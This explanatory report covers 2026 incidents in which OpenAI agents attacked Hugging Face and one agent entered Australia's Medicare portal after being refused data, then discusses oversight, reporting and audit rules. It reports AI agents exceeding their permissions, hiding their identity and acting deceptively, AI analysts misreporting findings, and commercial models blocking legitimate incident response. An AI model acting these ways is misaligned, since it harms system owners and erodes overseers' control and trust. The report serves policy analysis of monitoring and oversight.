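Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine, which would take one person over 280 hours at one minute each. AI agents did the analysis in hours. Staff first tried commercial models, but these blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run on their own computers. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so responders who stopped there could have left most of the secrets in use.

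Three METR investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. METR identified about 63,000 separate messages, which would take 175 hours to read at ten seconds each. It also had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person would need more than 32 working years to read them all.

The investigators first had to establish whether they had the right records. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, selected with search terms related to the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. From this sample, they concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

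AI agents did most of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check fully. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a plainly deceptive act at Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review that episode, it suggested the earlier summary might have overstated the problem.

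The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers, so a second review by the same model was a weak safeguard. METR found no case of its AI analysts deliberately lying but could not rule it out. It also judged that the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without these analysts.

The outside review offers little evidence on how OpenAI's staff responded. Fortune reports that OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but that almost all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs, so the account of the early alerts comes from OpenAI's own report.

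METR took no payment, though it accepted free computing credits. It acknowledged that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. It also could not run the main model involved. METR proposes that investigators should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

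### Eighty-three days before Australia was told

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines asked for data and was refused. It then entered an old statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The Australian government believes the agent did not access any personal data.

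OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training. On 10 September it emailed the government at a general address for reporting security faults. Staff reportedly checked that address once a day, but nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in November. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

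Information Age dates the access to 19 June, Australian time, which means the prime minister's office learned of it about 92 days later. OpenAI did not notice the access for the first 53 days, then took another 30 days to tell the government. The information took a further nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to disclose the intrusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI staff had known about the intrusion for around three weeks by then, though Altman may not have.

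SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in late September and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon told the committee that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion, into a research database at the state's crime statistics office. It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from its discovery.

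Anthropic, whose own models had accessed real systems during cybersecurity tests, also appeared at the hearing. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A person spending one second on each record would need more than 55,000 hours to review 200 million, so software must have done nearly all of this work. The result is therefore reassuring only if the software would have missed few such cases.

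The table compares the OpenAI incidents, including the June break-in on its own server.

| Event | Who noticed | Time to discovery | Time from discovery to notice | Who did the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then responders after an outage | 1 day to the first alert, 9 to finding the administrator account | 1 day, to JFrog | OpenAI and JFrog |
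| Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | About 2 days | 3 days, to the public | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's role in that attack | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day, to Hugging Face | OpenAI, on its own systems |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | 53 days | 30 days, to the government | OpenAI added safeguards in training; repairs to the portal not disclosed |
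| New South Wales crime database | OpenAI's live monitoring | Not disclosed | Reportedly within 48 hours | Not disclosed |

Hugging Face found its intruder much faster than OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion, but the comparison is partly unfair. The attack on Hugging Face involved thousands of actions on systems its staff were watching, whereas the Medicare agent copied files from an old website. Monitoring may more typically have to catch quiet intrusions by single agents, and more of them may remain undiscovered.

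### What a reporting deadline would change

Companies in Australia can still decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it ordered after the Medicare case. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that they include mandatory reporting within a set time and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A new regulator would evaluate models and impose penalties. The government has not yet set the deadline or defined which behaviour companies must report. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a duty to report.

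A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only part of the delay. With a 72-hour limit, for example, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did, but the intrusion would still have gone undiscovered for 53 days. A company that never looked for incidents would have nothing to report, so the rules also need to require monitoring or regular reviews. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which should make them less reluctant to look.

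Governments also need staff to receive the reports. A three-day reporting deadline achieves little if the report then takes nine days to reach someone who can act on it. Australia's police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare case because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Pausing agents when people cannot keep up

People from across OpenAI responded to the July attack, along with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered METR's questions. A company can reassign staff like this for a few weeks, but hiring and training experienced responders takes longer than that, and much longer than stopping agents.

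A company can pause agents to match their number to the people available to oversee them. If 12 responders can each investigate five alerts a day, or 60 in total, and the company's agents raise 100, the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 200 after five days. If the company then stops half the agents, new alerts fall to 50 a day and the responders clear the backlog in 20 days. If it stops all of them, clearing the backlog takes a little over three days.

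Under OpenAI's updated procedures, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if the paged staff do not answer.

Under the rule, a false alarm that takes four hours to investigate stops harmless work for three and a half hours. Responders who face many such alarms may feel pressure to dismiss the next one early, much as tired users of coding agents approve commands without reading them. Whether the rule works will therefore depend on how often alarms are false and whether enough people can investigate them quickly.

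A pause also has to last until people understand what went wrong. OpenAI suspended some of its tests in early July while engineers replaced the package server, then restarted them although its incident leaders did not understand how the agents were cooperating. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. After that attack, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model involved.

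A company mostly loses research time when it stops an internal test, whereas Waymo had to consider its passengers when it suspended its taxis during the San Francisco blackout.

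## Who chooses the uses: the EU AI Act and the US federal government

OpenAI decided for itself which tests its agents would take in July and when to stop them. Many other organisations have less freedom, because governments restrict some uses of AI and require human oversight of others. The European Union's AI Act applies such rules to both companies and public bodies. The main US federal rules bind only federal agencies, and each agency decides which of its own uses need extra care.

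### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

EU legislators made the first choices in the AI Act, which bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and lists eight areas in which an AI system usually counts as high-risk, including hiring, education and policing. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts as high-risk. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

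The provider then declares what its system is for, and this intended purpose largely determines how the law treats it. The same model is high-risk if it's sold for ranking job applicants, but usually not if it's sold as a writing assistant. A provider can also claim an exemption for a system in a listed area if the system doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption.

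The deployer chooses how the system is actually used and must follow the provider's instructions. An employee may type the requests, but the legal duties fall on the employer.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. The overseer must also be able to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also names automation bias as a tendency that overseers should be aware of.

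These requirements concern what an overseer is able to do, so a system could comply even if its overseer never disagreed with it. Cigna's medical directors also had the authority to overrule their software, but according to ProPublica they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

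Neither article sets a supervision ratio. If an employer gave one trained person 2,000 decisions to oversee in an eight-hour day, that person would have about 14 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that the person lacks the necessary support, but the Act contains no threshold that would settle the dispute.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a staffing rule in its requirements for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person spent five minutes on each match, checking 1,000 matches a day would take about 167 hours, or about 21 full-time employees. For other high-risk uses, the deployer decides how many people are enough, guided by the provider's instructions.

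If a serious incident occurs, the deployer must tell the provider immediately, and the provider must report it to a national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 30 days after discovering it. Even in Europe, the Act's deadline would probably not have applied, because it covers high-risk systems on the market and OpenAI's agent was still in training.

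The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for those in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Europe therefore has no record yet of how well overseers appointed under Article 26 perform.

### Chief AI officers and minimum practices

American agencies have already had to follow similar rules, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Each agency must have a chief AI officer, who keeps an inventory of its AI uses and tracks the risky ones.

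A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, eligibility for benefits and federal hiring, but an agency can document why a particular use on the list doesn't qualify.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also give people affected by a decision access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal, and let users and the public give feedback. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop the use unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.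 Small, time-limited pilots are exempt. OMB does not set a supervision ratio either.

| Decision or duty | EU AI Act | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Define which uses are risky | Legislators | OMB |
| Decide whether a particular system qualifies | Provider | The agency |
| Choose the use | Deployer | The agency |
| Test the system beforehand | Provider | The agency |
| Oversee it in daily use | People the deployer assigns | The agency's staff |
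| Check compliance from outside | National authorities | OMB, mainly through agencies' reports |

A federal agency therefore chooses a use, decides how risky it is and tests it. European providers also classify their own products, but national authorities will be able to challenge those classifications.

### What the federal inventory counts

The newest inventory, which OMB completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, of which 445 (12.3%) are high-impact. It excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase over 2024, which matches FedScoop's 2024 total of 2,133. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase because it starts from a lower total of 1,757.

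Some of the growth reflects changes in reporting rather than new uses. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase that Brookings measured. NASA attributed the jump to a change in what it reports, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

The number of uses is also a poor guide to how much oversight work there is. Only 1,040 of the entries were in operation, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's file. Most of the others were planned, being piloted or retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents and writing code, on the grounds that listing every instance would be impractical. More than three-quarters of the roughly two dozen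 largest agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. All of those employees' drafting with AI may appear as a single entry in each agency's inventory.

### How agencies met the April deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop those uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Of the 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics counted only 37 with an established fail-safe and 16 with an established appeal process.

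The second set of figures makes compliance look worse than it was. About 71% of the entries on safeguards are blank, but OMB required answers only for uses in full operation. Agencies answered the question on appeals in 128 entries. In 78 of these they described a process still under way, and in 34 they said the question didn't apply. But the agencies wrote these answers themselves, and no auditor has confirmed them. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the fiscal 2022 inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

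Around the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the missing information for 90 high-impact uses and stopped using four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

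Other agencies decided that some of their AI uses were no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Energy Department did it with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software, which had been the department's only high-impact uses in operation.

Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Energy Department had one for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it didn't label that tool high-impact. Agencies may prefer removing the high-impact label to using a waiver, because the chief AI officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, whereas a use that loses the label no longer has to follow any of the minimum practices.

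Checking all 445 high-impact uses once a year would take 44,500 hours, or only about 22 full-time employees across the government, assuming 100 hours per check, as in the earlier estimate for a hospital's models. But these employees would need the right skills, and Brookings counted only 160 federal postings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. The estimate also excludes overseeing individual decisions, which is a much larger job.

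### When human review removes the duty to test

The phrase "a principal basis" gives agencies a lot of discretion over which uses count as high-impact. The inventory contains 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies judged not to be. Brookings also identified 32 uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but did not label high-impact in 2025. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

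In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, applied this reasoning to hiring. It advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. In its view, the official's independent review justifies the decision, rather than the AI's output.

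The argument depends on the review being independent, which takes time. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the AI recommends 20 of them. At ten minutes per application, an official can review those 20 in a little over three hours. To find out whether the AI wrongly passed over anyone, the official would have to read the other 480 as well, which would bring the total to about 83 hours. An agency that bought the software to save those 80 hours has a strong incentive to treat the shorter review as sufficient.

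Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that an AI system's summaries and recommendations will still strongly influence who gets hired. Under OPM's approach, human review also exempts the system from mandatory testing and monitoring, so the agency may never learn whether the review catches the system's mistakes.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI plays any part in a decision. Her test would cover many more uses, including some trivial ones, but officials could apply it more consistently.

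### Whether required overseers correct mistakes

Both sets of rules assume that a suitable person, once appointed, will correct a system's errors. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on this assumption and argued that the evidence shows people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. Green also thinks that such policies do harm, because a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when it fails. In comments relayed by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, he adds that overseers often have to review many cases on a tight schedule.

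The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes its experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI system that discriminated and some with advice from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Loan officers might be more careful with real applicants than participants were in an experiment, but these participants did similar work for a living, which makes the result harder to dismiss than one from students.

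Overseers can also add mistakes. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases. An overseer corrects half of those errors but also overturns 5% of the 9,000 correct answers. This removes 500 mistakes and creates 450, so the total falls only to 950. If the overseer overturned 6% instead, the total would rise to 1,040. An agency that reports many overrides has therefore shown that its staff disagree with the software, but not that they reduce errors.

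Supporters of human oversight can reply that such failures are a reason to design oversight better and measure the results. The Swedish mammography trial is good evidence for this view, since specialists with access to the original images worked well with AI. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people advised by the fair system made less gender-biased choices than people without AI, which suggests that improving a bad system may achieve more than appointing someone to watch it.

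Measuring oversight need not take much of reviewers' time, because planted errors would work here as they would for coding agents and insurers. If reviewers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, their true correction rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Adding 100 correct recommendations would show how often they overturn good advice. At five minutes per case, all 200 cases would take about 17 hours.

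Green's own proposal is close to this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could proceed. Current rules are weaker. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the operators of high-impact AI periodically but sets no standard they must reach, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches.

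### Uses that nobody listed

Lists of approved or risky uses work best when an organisation buys each system for one purpose. An employee with a general-purpose agent can invent a new use by typing a sentence. If 10,000 employees at one agency each found one new use a year, the agency would have nearly three times as many uses as the whole federal inventory. If 1% of those affected somebody's rights, the chief AI officer would have to find 100 high-impact uses.

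Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If an admissions officer asks a writing assistant to rank applicants, the university might become responsible for testing and documenting a system it did not build. It seems right to put this burden on the organisation whose staff chose the use, but the university can't test or document that use if nobody has told it about the ranking.

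Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents fit the Act badly in other ways. The Act assumes that a system has clear limits when a deployer starts using it, its risks stay fairly stable, and each party has a well-defined role. Many agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, however much freedom they have. The company that trained the model may not know which tools a deployer has connected to it, and the deployer may know little about the model's weaknesses.

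One of their examples is a small vending business that Anthropic had Claude run in its offices. The business lost money at first, but newer models and better oversight tools improved its results considerably. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. A provider's test in one workplace may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in another.

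Federal agencies are also starting to use AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) cites a survey in which 15% of federal technology executives said their agencies had implemented agents and 53% said theirs were exploring or piloting them. ServiceNow, which sells agent software, sponsored the survey. The Internal Revenue Service uses Salesforce's agents to process customer requests, and Salesforce says the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions.

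Limits like these can be more dependable than a list of uses. An agent with no access to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever an employee asks. Permissions do less to control advice, because an employee can still paste a job application into a chat window and ask for an opinion.

### Agents without a named owner

When an agent causes harm, someone has to establish who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap", in which technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not whether that permission was valid or who is legally responsible. The paper also says that agents are in use without approval in most organisations, and that directors often don't know. It gives no figures to support this, so the number of agents without an owner is unknown.

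For an ordinary deployment, the gap may be smaller than the term suggests. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from several companies act together, or when an agent behaves in a way that neither its provider nor its deployer foresaw. Courts are also beginning to consider what providers owe the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

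Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would link every agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, with software that checks the agent's authority each time it acts. It could have shortened the search for the attacker after the Hugging Face break-in if the agents had been registered and had not hidden their identity. But it would not give owners more time to supervise their agents. If a manager owns 500 agents and each needs one six-minute decision a week, those decisions take 50 hours a week.

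## Outside auditors of AI companies

A company that tests its own AI system also decides what to look for and what to publish. Waymo, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied most of the figures on their own systems, and outsiders have checked few of those figures. Before 2026, very few laws required an outside audit of an AI system. The best-known, in New York City, has had poor results.

### What an auditor can examine

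Auditors can test a model by giving it tasks and measuring how often it does something dangerous. They can also review the developer's safety procedures, using records and staff interviews to check whether the company did what it promised. A third kind of audit covers a single deployment, including the instructions, tools and permissions that a customer has added.

If an audit of a model takes 5,000 hours and covers 10 million identical instances, that is 1.8 seconds of auditing per instance. But the audit doesn't cover what each customer has connected to the model. Suppose 10,000 customers have each added their own software, and auditing each deployment takes 100 hours, as in the earlier estimate for a hospital's models. Auditing them all would take a million hours, or 500 working years.

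The conclusions also depend on how much the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors typically spend a few weeks querying several versions of a model and receive a little non-public information. A more extensive assessment takes months and adds internal documents, interviews in several departments, deeper access to the system and some continuous monitoring. At the highest level, auditors continuously verify the company's claims and look for attempts to deceive them, so they must fully understand the company's systems, hardware and governance.

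### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome.

The audit checks whether the tool favours some groups over others by race, gender and combinations of the two. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low one, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

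The ratio can be misleading in small groups. If the most-selected group has a selection rate of 50% and a tool selects eight of 20 candidates from another group, the ratio is 0.8. One fewer selection would lower it to 0.7. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, so software that chose people at random would score close to 1.

Auditors often lack the access to look further. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, notes that neither the employer nor its auditor can typically see the vendor's training data or how the software works internally. The city's rules largely let auditors decide what access and evidence they need, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

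Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for the documents of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that around 25 companies citywide had published audits by September 2024. It also reported that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools because of the law, which would reduce the number of audits without breaking any rule.

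The low numbers don't prove that employers are breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Federal agencies have similar discretion to decide whether AI is "a principal basis" for a decision.

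Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers may also be withholding bad results. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* reports the researchers' explanation that a company's lawyers might see breaking the law as less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, a single violation costs $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit can cost much more.

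### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. Rejected candidates seldom know that software played a part, so complaints are a poor way to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate.

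A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some figures from the Comptroller's audit. The department received two complaints. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The city's telephone service sent only three of 12 test calls to the right place. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

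Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). New York City's rule instead requires employers to measure and disclose discrimination.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The 2026 schemes mostly cover the companies that develop the most capable models. Two states passed laws, the European Commission gained new powers, and the companies made voluntary promises.

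| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | After a bad result | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Public report; the state can sue over violations | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Any company that volunteers | No liability for missing a standard alone | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Corrective orders, recall or a fine | Powers available since August |
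| White House Accord | Each signatory | Its board committee oversees repairs | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | No legal penalty | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit them |

### Illinois and California

Illinois' governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July, with support from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The law requires independent audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California and New York also have laws on the safety of such models, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

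Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The auditor checks every year whether the developer has followed the framework and met the law's other requirements on safety practices and disclosure. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting safety practices to demonstrating that they work.

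The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. It could set the thresholds too high, follow its own rules and still receive a good report. An auditor can recommend improvements to the developer's compliance procedures, but the law doesn't require the auditor to test the model independently.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The framework has to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running internally.

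Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A critical report brings no automatic penalty. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. Damage to a company's reputation may deter it more than the fines, provided the redactions leave enough for readers to judge.

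On 9 September, California's governor signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any company to hire one. SB 813, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also create procedures for suspending an organisation that has conflicts of interest or fails to keep proper records. Companies have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because they can use it as evidence if sued over harm caused by their AI, though the court need not treat it as decisive.

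The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit covered by the law must be registered, and the state can remove auditors who break its rules, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Accountants, whom another state board already supervises, are exempt from some requirements. The final version of the law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. An early draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit.

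Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028. California must finish its criteria by that month, but its register does not have to open until a year later. The first Illinois audits may therefore begin before any state has a working system for recognising qualified auditors.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model's usual interface or source code. It can use these powers when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

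The penalties can also be much larger than in Illinois. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

When a regulator chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has no commercial reason to please the company. But the Act does not require the Commission to examine every developer each year, so a company might go a long time without an outside evaluation. Illinois audits, by contrast, happen whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

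### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

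The agreement sets no common testing method and names no auditor for all the companies, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could commission months of work with access to internal records while another paid for a few weeks of outside testing, and both would have kept their promise. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies being audited will help write their auditors' rules.

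The companies later agreed on dates with the administration. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The Accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

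Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company over a longer period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to this in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can follow decisions as staff make them, and could ask about an ignored alert the same day, when an annual auditor might read about it months later.

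Long contact also has drawbacks. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions, and the company can withdraw a voluntary invitation. METR's worry about discouraging other companies had already affected how it edited its report on OpenAI.

### How many auditors are available

Governments employ few people who could examine the most capable models. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 employees, including lawyers and administrators. Both organisations also have other duties.

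The private market looks much larger. A 2024 count for the British government found 524 UK firms, with about 12,600 employees in total, that supplied AI assurance (services that test or check AI systems). Only 84 of the firms specialised in this work. The others included companies that offer it alongside other services, so the total is a poor guide to how many people could test a model for dangerous abilities.

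There are few enough developers that the number of auditors needed should not in itself be an obstacle. If ten companies qualify under the Illinois law and each audit occupies ten people for three months, the audits would take 25 working years in total. That would require 25 auditors if the work were spread evenly over the year, but 100 if all ten audits began in January 2028. Staggering the dates would therefore make the audits much easier for a young profession to staff.

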